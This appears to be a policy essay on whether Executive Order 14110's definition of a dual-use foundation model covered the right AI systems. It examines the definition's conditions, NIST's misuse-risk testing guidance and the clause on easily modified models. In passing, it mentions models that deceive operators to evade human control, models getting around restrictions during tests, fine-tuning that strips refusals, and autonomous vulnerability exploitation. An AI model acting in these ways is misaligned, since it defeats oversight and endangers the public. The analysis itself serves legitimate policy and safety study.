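# Whether Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model captured the right AI systems

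## The definition, its uses and the two ways it could fail

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on October 30, 2023, and his successor, Donald Trump, revoked it on January 20, 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order covered subjects from visas for engineers to the labelling of synthetic images, but several of its provisions concerned a small class of powerful AI models that might help people build weapons or break into computers. Section 3(k) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), calls a model of this class a "dual-use foundation model" and defines the term.

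"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. An AI model that can find flaws in software fits the description well enough, since a defender can use it to repair the flaws and an attacker can use it to exploit them.

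Special duties for one category of product work only if people can tell what belongs to it. Otherwise, some companies comply unnecessarily out of caution and others break the rule by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, starts from this point. Section 3(k) raises the further worry that the definition could cover the wrong models even when companies apply it correctly.

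### The technical terms

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Anyone with a copy of the parameters and enough hardware can run the model.

A developer trains a foundation model once, on a very large and varied body of data, and the developer or its customers then adapt it to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind one version of the chatbot ChatGPT, was the familiar example when Biden signed the order.

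Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and a model ten times as large trained on a tenth of the text takes the same number. The difference between parameters and compute matters because the order relied on parameters in one place and on compute in another.

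Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is cheap. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes by experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre wrote that a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train and a few hundred dollars to modify. The most expensive models have become more expensive since then, but the gap explains much of the wording of section 3(k). Companies often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and Scharre noted that others can easily train the refusals away.

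### Section 3(k), condition by condition

The definition has five conditions. To be a dual-use foundation model, an AI model has to meet all of them:

- It "is trained on broad data". A model that has learned only from chest X-rays fails here.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", a method of training that needs no human labels.
- It "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". This is the parameter floor.
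- It "is applicable across a wide range of contexts". This condition and the one on broad data are the generality conditions.
- It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This is the capability test, and the words about easy modification are the modification clause.

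The definition gives three examples of dangerous performance: making it much easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. The words "such as by" introduce the list, so an official could add to it. Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" in November 2023, though he saw early signs of the abilities in the best models of the time. Under the definition's closing sentence, a model still qualifies if its developer has added safeguards that try to keep users away from the dangerous capability.

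The word "and" before the last condition joins the conditions, so a model that fails any one of them is outside the definition, however dangerous it may be. A model with 5 billion parameters that could walk an amateur through making a nerve agent would be too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, even if it passed the capability test more clearly than any other model in the world. A very large model that designs dangerous viruses would also be excluded if it had been trained only on genetic sequences, because its training data would not be broad.

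California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, shows how much a definition's scope depends on whether its criteria are joined by "and" or "or". An early version covered models above a training compute threshold, or models that could be expected to perform as well as those above it. The final version covered models that were above the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* points out that the "or" widened the bill's reach and guarded against missing capable models, while the "and" narrowed it and guarded against catching cheap ones. Section 3(k) in effect uses "and" four times, which strongly favours a narrow definition.

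The condition on self-supervision is looser than the others, because the definition requires only that a model "generally uses" it. In self-supervised training, the data supply the answers. A training program hides the next word of a sentence, the model predicts it, and the program compares the prediction with the actual word. Nobody has to label the data, so developers can train on a large part of the public internet. Nearly every large language model begins this way, but developers then usually add training on examples that people have written or with rewards for good answers. A definition that allowed only self-supervision would have excluded almost all of these models.

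The adverb "generally" prevents this, but it has two readings. It may mean that the model itself mostly uses self-supervision, or that models of this kind typically do. A large model trained by a quite different method would fall outside the definition on the first reading but might stay in on the second. The difference has had little practical effect so far. More importantly, "generally" modifies only the self-supervision condition. It does not modify the requirements that a model have tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across many contexts, so it does not bring in a model that narrowly misses either of them.

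Section 3 defines thirty-three terms, including "floating-point operation" and "watermarking", but not "broad data", "wide range of contexts", "high levels of performance" or "easily modified". The parameter floor is also imprecise, because "tens of billions" could begin at 10 billion or at 20 billion.

### Where the order used the term

Section 4 put the definition to three quite different uses.

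Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The guidelines were for developers of AI, "especially of dual-use foundation models". The section also called for advice on secure software development for such models. The term served here more to emphasize these models than to exclude others, since a developer whose model fell just outside the definition in section 3(k) could follow the same guidelines.

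Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. To make the reports compulsory, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The companies had to describe their training activities, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected the weights against theft, and hand over the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST's guidance was ready, those results had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run such tests or to get permission before releasing a model. As Scharre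 observed, it also left open what would happen if officials thought a company's precautions inadequate.

A second, separate test governed these reports. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, section 4.2(b) required them for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. This test did not depend on a model's parameter count, generality or dangerous capabilities.

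Section 4.6 covered models with "widely available" weights, such as those a developer posts online for anyone to download. The order cited "substantial benefits to innovation" from such releases and "substantial security risks", in particular that people would remove a model's safeguards. The section did not restrict these releases. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations, and any limit on publishing weights would have had to come afterwards.

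The deadlines fell in January and July 2024, and the order itself lasted 448 days. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and confirmed the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter on March 17, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation does not amount to a judgement on section 3(k). Executive Order 14148 cancelled 78 executive actions at once, and its stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, inflation and climate policy. It mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of the order it revoked. A separate clause required White House officials to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders.

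The problem of definition returned within a year and a half, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not define that term. It directed agencies to determine by August 1, with the help of classified tests, which models have the cyber capabilities to qualify.

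### Two kinds of error

A legal definition can be over-inclusive, covering things that do not pose the danger it targets, or under-inclusive, missing things that do. Most legal definitions have both faults.

Suppose there are 20 models in the world and 5 of them are dangerous. A definition covers 8 models, of which 4 are dangerous. It makes four errors of over-inclusion, the harmless models it covers, and one error of under-inclusion, the dangerous model it misses. It correctly leaves out the other 11 harmless models. Whether that is a good result depends on the measure used. The definition covers 80 percent of the dangerous models, but half of the models it covers are harmless, and their developers are burdened needlessly.

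The arithmetic doesn't show whether the definition is good enough, because the two errors do different amounts of harm, which depend on what happens to a model that meets the definition. Suppose that a needless report does society 1 unit of harm, through the staff time it takes and the risk of a leak from government files. A needless ban on publishing a model's weights does 30 units, since researchers and small companies lose a tool they could have used. Missing a dangerous model does 50, whether the definition triggers a report or a ban. These figures are invented and only their proportions matter, but they allow a comparison of the definition above with a narrower one and a wider one.

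| Definition | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if the duty is to report | Total cost if the duty is not to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (catches 3) | 0 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle (catches 8) | 4 | 1 | 54 | 170 |
| Wide (catches 17) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 360 |

Of the three definitions, the wide one is by far the best for reports and the worst for limits on publication, because the same list of models can be too short for one purpose and much too long for another.

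The table has a weakness, because a missed report probably does less damage than a missed ban. A report only informs the government, and under Executive Order 14110 the government had no stated next step. If missing a dangerous model counts as just 5 units where the duty is to report, the totals in that column become 10, 9 and 12, and the middle definition has the lowest total by one unit. So the popular argument that the definition should be broad because reporting is little burden is sound only if officials can do something useful with what they learn.

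The harm from an error in section 3(k) depends on how the definition is used, and Biden used the same one for guidance, compulsory reports and the study of open weights. In guidance, an error in either direction does little harm. In reporting, including too many models is a nuisance, and a real burden for a small company without a legal department. A limit on releasing weights never came into force, but people who release models openly had most reason to fear that use, because restricting each harmless model that met the definition would have done serious harm. People who disagree about whether the definition was too broad or too narrow may have different uses in mind.

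### A precise rule or an open standard

Any rule will be somewhat over- and under-inclusive. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) built an account of law around this point in *Playing by the Rules*. A rule targets a feature that usually accompanies some harm, and it applies even where the harm is absent. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches the careful driver on an empty road, and a drinking age of 21 lets through plenty of adults who cannot drink responsibly. DeCew's review of the book discusses both examples and reports that Schauer does not consider such rules defective. A counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

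That seems a fair standard for section 3(k) as well. One dangerous model with 5 billion parameters does not show that the parameter floor was a mistake, just as one reckless 40-year-old does not show that the drinking age is. To make that case, a critic has to say roughly how many such models there are, how much harm they could do, and whether the drafters could have drawn a better line in 2023.

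The alternative to a rule is a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, because both rules and standards can be very detailed.

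Section 3(k) contains both a rule and a standard. The parameter floor is close to a rule, though loosely worded, and a developer can check it in a minute. The capability test is a standard, because nobody can determine whether a model shows "high levels of performance" at a dangerous task as certainly as they can count its parameters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that developers generally cannot measure capabilities until after training. This is awkward because the duty also applied to companies that only intended to build such a model, and they would have had to predict the result of a test that nobody could yet run.

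Standards still have some advantages over rules. A rule takes work mainly when it is drafted, while a standard takes work each time it is applied, so a standard takes less work overall when cases are few. Only a handful of companies train the largest models. In a field that moves quickly, a rule also has to be redrafted. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS experts, described the same trade-off when the order appeared, between technical thresholds that risk going out of date and principles that avoid this but are ambiguous.

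The choice also determines who makes the decision. Schauer's book defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers, and section 3(k) illustrates this. The White House drafters settled the question of size themselves. They left the question of dangerous capability to whoever applied the definition first, which in practice means a company's own lawyers and engineers, with the Commerce Department able to disagree later.

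The definition joins its conditions with "and", so adding a condition can only exclude models. The parameter floor and the generality conditions can therefore exclude dangerous models, but they cannot bring in harmless ones. A harmless model is covered only if someone reads the capability test generously, by counting a mediocre performance as high or a difficult modification as easy. A strict reading of that test excludes dangerous models that meet every other condition.

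## The test of dangerous capability

By late 2023, there was little dispute that the models behind the big chatbots met four of the five conditions in section 3(k). They were trained on broad data, mostly by self-supervision, were very large, and had a wide range of uses. Only the fifth condition, the capability test, could separate the dangerous models among them from the harmless ones. It requires "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

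The wording attaches the risk to the tasks rather than the model. Read literally, it covers a model that does well at a dangerous task, even if a criminal could get the same help from a textbook or a rival product. This mattered when officials tried to turn the phrase into something a company could measure.

### The three listed dangers

The weapons example concerns models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Because of the "or", help with a single step is enough. But the example covers only non-experts, so a model that saved an experienced virologist six months of work without helping beginners would not fit it.

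"Barrier" can mean several things. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), drafted under the order, separates technical barriers, such as hands-on laboratory skill, from operational ones, such as equipment, money and suppliers who screen their customers. It also includes motivational barriers, such as the belief that the project is too hard to attempt. A model cannot supply a laboratory, but it can help a beginner work out why an experiment failed and may suggest ways to manage with less equipment.

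The cyber example covers "powerful" attacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider do what the owner never intended. The model has to help both find these flaws and use them in attacks, against a wide range of targets. Because the example does not mention non-experts, it would include a model that only a skilled intelligence service could use, though not one that merely wrote convincing scam emails. NIST pointed out that a common website flaw is far easier to find and exploit than one in a hardened operating system or firewall, and the definition does not settle whether a model that can manage only the easy kind enables "powerful" operations.

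The last example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The danger may come from the model itself, which might hide what it is doing from the people who run it. The word "permitting" would also fit a model that helps a person hide something from the authorities.

The words "such as" in the definition let NIST add other dangers. Its 2024 and 2025 drafts included the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent. These do grave harm to victims, but a model needs much less ability to make such an image than to break into an operating system. The 2025 draft described them as current harms and the development of a chemical or biological weapon as a potential future one. On that reading, some models already passed the capability test, and only the other four conditions kept the definition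 narrow.

That reading does little harm in voluntary guidance, but it would have been much harder to defend in a compulsory reporting rule, because officials can't use an already common ability to identify the few models they most need to know about.

### The objection that the test is too vague

The definition does not specify whether "substantially" lowering the barrier refers to a ratio or a difference. Suppose that 2 out of 100 beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure without a model, and 4 out of 100 complete it with one. These figures are invented, but results of this kind are quite possible. Someone worried about weapons would say that the model substantially lowered the barrier because it doubled the number of successes, while a sceptic would say that it hardly lowered the barrier because 96 out of 100 still fail.

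"High levels of performance" has the same defect. A model's performance might be high compared with last year's models, an ordinary person or a specialist. A model as good as the average specialist would rank high against ordinary people but only average against specialists. The order also does not specify how often a model has to succeed. NIST noted that the success rate needed depends on the attack, because an attacker who tests an exploit on his own machine can try hundreds of times, while one who uses it against a closely watched target may get only one attempt.

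The Commerce Department could have filled the gap in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a client note by Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, observed that the proposal repeated the order's examples without otherwise defining a serious risk to security, health or safety. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of the department, recommended that the government establish criteria for deciding which dual-use foundation models should be tested before their developers release the weights, so it evidently did not think section 3(k) had done this.

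The order also did not assign an official to decide whether a particular model met the definition. The developer decided first, and it had reasons to conclude that its model did not. It may also have had reasons not to test its model, because a company that ran no red-team tests had no results to hand over. Judging capability through voluntary testing therefore favours developers that know least about their own models.

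Companies that only intended to build such a model could not rely on a forecast either. In the CNAS notes on the order, Caleb Withers wrote that models were improving steadily but that it was difficult to predict exactly when new kinds of ability would emerge. NIST similarly wrote that more data, computing power and parameters often improve a model but are imprecise guides to any particular dangerous ability.

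The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the duty applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. A company needed to know only that its model might be dangerous. This made the duty workable before training but also broad, since almost any very large training run might produce a dangerous ability.

How much the test's vagueness matters depends on how many models fall near the line. No careful definition is needed to see that a model that cannot write a working program is no danger to computer networks. Courts also apply vague words like "reasonable" and "substantial" every day. Vagueness is the biggest problem when a company faces a legal duty, has a borderline model, and cannot ask anyone for a ruling.

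A precise figure in the October 2023 order would have had to rely on the tests available then, which were mostly written questions. By January 2025, according to NIST, the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than real misuse. Scores on such tests would soon have stopped distinguishing leading models from one another.

### Why regulators kept the test anyway

The main argument for a capability test is that regulators are worried about what a model can do. Its size and the computing power used to train it matter only as clues to that. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* make this argument, although the center is part of a think tank that generally warns against burdening innovation and might have been expected to oppose any threshold. The center asked the bureau to replace its computing threshold with one based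 on performance, because some models trained with enormous computing power pose little threat and some trained with less could pose a great deal. It also wanted the threshold to change as models and risks changed.

Even people who prefer a size limit as a simple proxy for danger need a capability test to find out whether the proxy works. A size limit fails if it misses a dangerous small model or catches a harmless large one, and the only way to show that it has done so is to measure what the models can do.

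The White House drafters gave the definition's vague words some support. Besides the red-teaming guidelines, the order directed NIST to launch an initiative on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also directed the Department of Energy to build tools that could evaluate at least nuclear, biological, chemical and critical-infrastructure threats, including in systems somewhat more advanced than the current ones. It is sensible to define the danger in general terms and leave the measurements to technical agencies, provided that the agencies produce them.

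### What NIST drafted

NIST published its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, the month the 270-day deadline expired. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it. NIST released an expanded draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. Its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until March 15, nearly eight weeks after the revocation.

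Both drafts are voluntary, and both repeat the definition in section 3(k) word for word. NIST asked developers to estimate, before training, what the new model will be able to do. They look for "proxy models", models already in use with similar abilities, and reason from what people have done with those. They then write threat profiles, each naming a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker has to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm that would follow. After training, they test the model on those tasks, try to break its safeguards, and decide whether to release it, delay it or restrict who can use it.

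The 2025 draft is more specific about the tests. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST described four kinds:

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds or thousands of questions to a model. They are cheap and quick.
- Assistant tasks ask the model for something a person in a laboratory might need, such as a complete protocol, and specialists then grade the answer.
- In expert assessments, virologists and other specialists question the model freely and judge how useful it would be to an attacker.
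- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't, on the same task.

NIST considered uplift studies more reliable than expert opinion because they measure what people actually achieve. Studies in a real laboratory are the most informative and the most expensive. Nobody should have beginners make a real pathogen to see whether they can, so NIST preferred a safe substitute, such as a harmless virus that takes similar skills to produce.

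The draft offers a cheaper method to developers who cannot afford such a study. Suppose researchers have tested model A in a laboratory study and know how much it helped. If model B does significantly worse than A on written questions about laboratory work, its developer may conclude that B presents a manageable risk. This comparison is the closest either draft comes to a usable standard, but it can only clear weaker models. If B does better than A, the developer learns that B may be more dangerous, but not by how much.

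In NIST's worked example for cyberattacks, a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks cause $4 billion of damage a year (an invented figure), the model adds $1 billion. NIST warned that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The added damage would be lower if the additional targets are harder to break into, and higher if quicker attacks attract more attackers.

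Neither the calculation nor the laboratory tests include a threshold for serious risk. In its 2024 draft, NIST asked each organisation to set its own threshold by identifying the level of misuse risk it "considers unacceptable" for each threat profile and weighing it against the model's benefits. The 2025 draft drops this as a separate step and refers to the organisation's own "risk tolerances". Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions while both following the guidelines.

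The order asked NIST for guidelines on testing and managing risk, not for a decision on which models met section 3(k), so it would be unfair to fault NIST for leaving that question open. But no other agency decided it either. By January 2025 developers had much better guidance on how to collect evidence but still had no way of knowing how much was enough, so the vagueness objection was as strong as it had been in October 2023.

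NIST's method also differs from the definition in that the 2025 draft covers only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what attackers can already do with other models, software and books. If two companies release equally capable models a month apart, the later one adds little risk, but section 3(k), read literally, treats both models alike.

The marginal approach makes sense for a company deciding how many safeguards to build, since safeguards on the later model achieve little if the earlier one is freely available without them. It works less well in a definition, because whether a model qualified would depend on what competitors had already released, and small increases in capability could add up to a large one across the industry without any single increase looking serious. A government that wants reports to learn what the country's models can do has good reason to prefer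 the literal reading.

Both drafts help least with the test of evasion of human control, because they cover only deliberate misuse by people and so leave out a model that deceives its own operators. The introduction to the 2024 draft listed "aid deception and obfuscation" among the misuse risks, but the corresponding sentence in the 2025 draft does not.

NIST acknowledged limits in its testing methods that could make the definition too broad or too narrow. A model may show a dangerous ability on a simple benchmark but not under realistic conditions, so a definition applied with simple tests would cover harmless models. A company's testers may also put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a determined attacker would, and the definition would then miss a dangerous model. To reduce the risk of missing dangerous models, NIST advised testers to improve the model's results with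 better prompts, additional software and fine-tuning, and to allow for techniques that users discover after release. For chemical and biological risks, it asked developers to err on the side of caution when results conflict.

Industry groups doubted that the methods for measuring misuse risk were ready. In response to NIST's 2024 draft, the Software & Information Industry Association asked NIST to acknowledge how poorly anyone can yet measure that risk and to label some of the practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treats all dual-use models alike. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which considered the draft a far better starting point than computing power, accepted that the link between a capability and actual harm can be unclear.

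### Models that have since come close

Reports published since the order, by developers and others, give the best available picture of the systems the definition should have captured. In some cases a company has applied a label as a precaution because it cannot show that a model is safe, and in others someone has measured a dangerous ability. News coverage tends to conflate the two.

OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are High and Critical. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without claiming definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks. According to the model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests,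 this was the company's first launch treated as High in that field, again as a precaution.

The evidence on cyberattacks then became more direct. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, said its model Claude Mythos had autonomously found hundreds of vulnerabilities in critical systems across the United States and crafted attacks against them. This almost exactly matches Executive Order 14110's cyber example of automated discovery and exploitation against many targets. Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders evidently took the claim seriously, since several large financial institutions asked for early access to such models. The announcement may also have prompted the classified assessments in Trump's order of June 2026.

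In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it named Astra as the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was judging its own model under its own framework, and a Critical rating there may not match what section 3(k) means by "powerful" operations.

For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised laboratory trial reported in 2026, which found that AI models gave novices no significant help. NIST rated this kind of study most highly, and it closely matches the order's wording because it tests whether non-experts do better with a model than without one. The result should lower confidence that the models of that time had substantially reduced the barrier for beginners.

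The trial used models from the middle of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory result for the models of 2026, so the effect of the newest models remains an open question. The trial's finding of no significant help also does not show that the models gave no help. NIST advised that uplift studies need enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about, and that analysts should look closely at the best performers, who may matter more than the average when one success is enough to cause a disaster. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large effect in 2025 but only weak evidence against a modest one.

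Developers and outside evaluators have reported that some models got around restrictions during tests, but there is no agreed measure of when evading human control amounts to a high level of performance.

The capability test works much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A tester can give a model a real piece of software in a sealed environment and see whether it breaks in, whereas testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon requires human volunteers, laboratory space and a harmless substitute for the weapon. If their developers' accounts are right, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra probably meet the cyber example. No model has a measured result that clearly meets the weapons example. This evidence covers only models that someone has tested and reported on, so it leaves out companies that publish nothing, however capable their models may be.

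The precautionary labels cover doubtful cases, for which section 3(k) has no rule. OpenAI's policy resolves doubt in favour of caution, while the definition requires that a model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance. A lawyer who applied those words to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 could have concluded in good faith that it was not a dual-use foundation model, even as OpenAI's engineers were adding safeguards on the assumption that it might be. The drafters could have closed this gap for reporting purposes by also covering any model whose developer could not rule out the danger.

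## Models that could be easily modified to become dangerous

The words "or could be easily modified to exhibit" in the capability test are one of the few parts of section 3(k) that widen the definition. They extend the test to what someone could turn a model into, so a developer also has to assess modified versions that do not exist yet.

The drafters had good reason to consider later changes to a model, because a developer does most of its testing before release, while customers and strangers may keep modifying the model for years. In Section 2(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, they expressed the hope that testing would help make AI systems "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". But the order doesn't define "easily" or "modified", and depending on how those words are read, the clause on easily modified models could add hardly any models or cover nearly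 every large one.

### What counts as a modification

Fine-tuning plainly modifies a model, because it changes the parameters. Other changes leave every parameter as it was and still make the model more useful. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the ways of improving a finished model into five groups, which overlap:

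- Tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting, which means changing the text a user gives the model, for instance by asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding, which is software that splits a job into parts, keeps notes and passes work between copies of the model. This is how developers turn a chatbot into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.
- Choosing among answers. The model tries a question many times, and a program picks the best or most common answer.
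- Better data for fine-tuning, sometimes written by a stronger model.

The order's other definitions support a narrow reading of "modified", under which only changes to a model's parameters count. Section 3 defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system, and an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates using AI. Section 3(k) concerns models, so a lawyer could argue that someone who connects a model to a web browser has built a new system and has not modified the model.

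The narrow reading leaves out changes that matter a good deal in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues with a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. When the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper, it could answer questions effectively without any change to its parameters. It is less clear how well such a model would do on a long, realistic task. Human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test.

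Combinations of models are even harder to fit into the definition. Two models may each do part of a job that neither could do alone. If the combination is dangerous, it is unclear from the clause whether both models meet the definition, only the more capable one does, or neither does.

### How easy, for whom and with what data

"Easily" could refer to money, time, skill or data, and a change can require little of one and a lot of another. One of the projects that Davidson and colleagues reviewed trained a model to check each step in the solution to a maths problem. This took about 0.001 percent of the computing used in the original training, but people had to label 800,000 steps by hand, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

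The clause is also in the passive voice, so it does not specify who modifies the model. This could be one of the developer's own engineers, a customer who pays to fine-tune the model through the company's service, a criminal who has downloaded the weights, or a foreign intelligence agency that has stolen them. If "easily" means easily for the developer, the clause is very broad, because a company that has just trained a model has the software, staff and data to train it further. If it means easily for an amateur with a laptop, the clause adds little beyond the removal of refusals.

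For the reporting duty, the most sensible reading is probably between the two, with "easily" meaning easily for a capable outsider. The order required companies to explain how they protected their weights against theft, and the thieves would presumably be skilled. No official adopted this reading or any other.

### Safeguards do not take a model out

The definition's last sentence covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse. Without this sentence, a company could have argued that a model that always refuses dangerous requests does not "exhibit" any dangerous ability.

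Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose weights anyone can download. They used long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score roughly 20 percent. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but it scored above the experts after the researchers retrained it. Testing only the released version would therefore not have shown how much the model knew.

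The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include roughly 375 companies, argued in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) that the definition's closing sentence has to be read together with the words "easily modified". On this reading, a model large enough to qualify would be excluded if its safeguards made it "extremely difficult to modify" for the dangerous purposes the order lists. SIIA warned that otherwise every large foundation model would come under section 4.2 and might face export controls as well.

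The argument works for some models but not for others. The closing sentence refers to safeguards that keep users from "the relevant unsafe capabilities", so it applies only to models that have them. It covers a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to, however good the safeguard is. It does not apply to a model that never acquired the ability, perhaps because its developer kept the dangerous material out of its training data. Whether that model meets the definition depends on how easily someone could teach it the ability, and a model that strongly resists such teaching should be outside the definition, as SIIA said.

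A developer would find that hard to prove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, discusses a method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge. The method lowered scores on a test of that knowledge and left general ability largely intact. The review treats the lower scores as only a proxy, because they do not show that the hazardous ability is completely or permanently gone.

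### Whether the clause covers every large model

The objection that the clause is far too broad begins with the nature of general-purpose models. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, an advocacy group's submission to the government, argued that general-purpose models are nearly always dual-use. The developer of a tool for repairing software flaws presumably understands security and can plan for its misuse. In a general model the danger comes from an all-purpose facility with language and code, not from any particular design choice. Garcia and colleagues mention the modification clause only in a footnote, but their point leads to an argument against it in four steps:

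1. Anyone with modest resources can make a large general model better at almost any task.
2. The dangerous tasks rely on ordinary skills such as programming and biology, so they are among the tasks at which the model can improve.
3. People who want to retrain a model for harm can get the data they need.
4. The improved model will then perform at a "high level".

If all four are true, every large general model passes the capability test, so the definition in effect covers any large model trained on broad data. However, the *Glossary* for the Commerce Department's NTIA study of open models notes that foundation models do not necessarily have dual-use abilities. The same study still uses "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms.

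The claim that models can be improved cheaply has the most evidence behind it. Davidson and colleagues measured improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance by the same amount. Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40 on a test, and 55 once it has a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to score 55, the search engine has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

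Davidson et al. (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. In one case, a model with 6.7 billion parameters learned to use a handful of tools and then beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Teaching the smaller model to use the tools took about 0.1 percent of the compute used in its original training. Across the techniques, the typical figure was below 1 percent. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, similarly report that retraining usually takes around 1 percent of the original compute, and about 14 percent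 in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

These figures are rough estimates from 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that the original researchers may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. Their formula estimated that one combination of techniques was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million, a result they considered implausible. The gains were also often confined to one kind of task, whereas a larger training run tends to improve a model at everything. For example, learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at chemistry.

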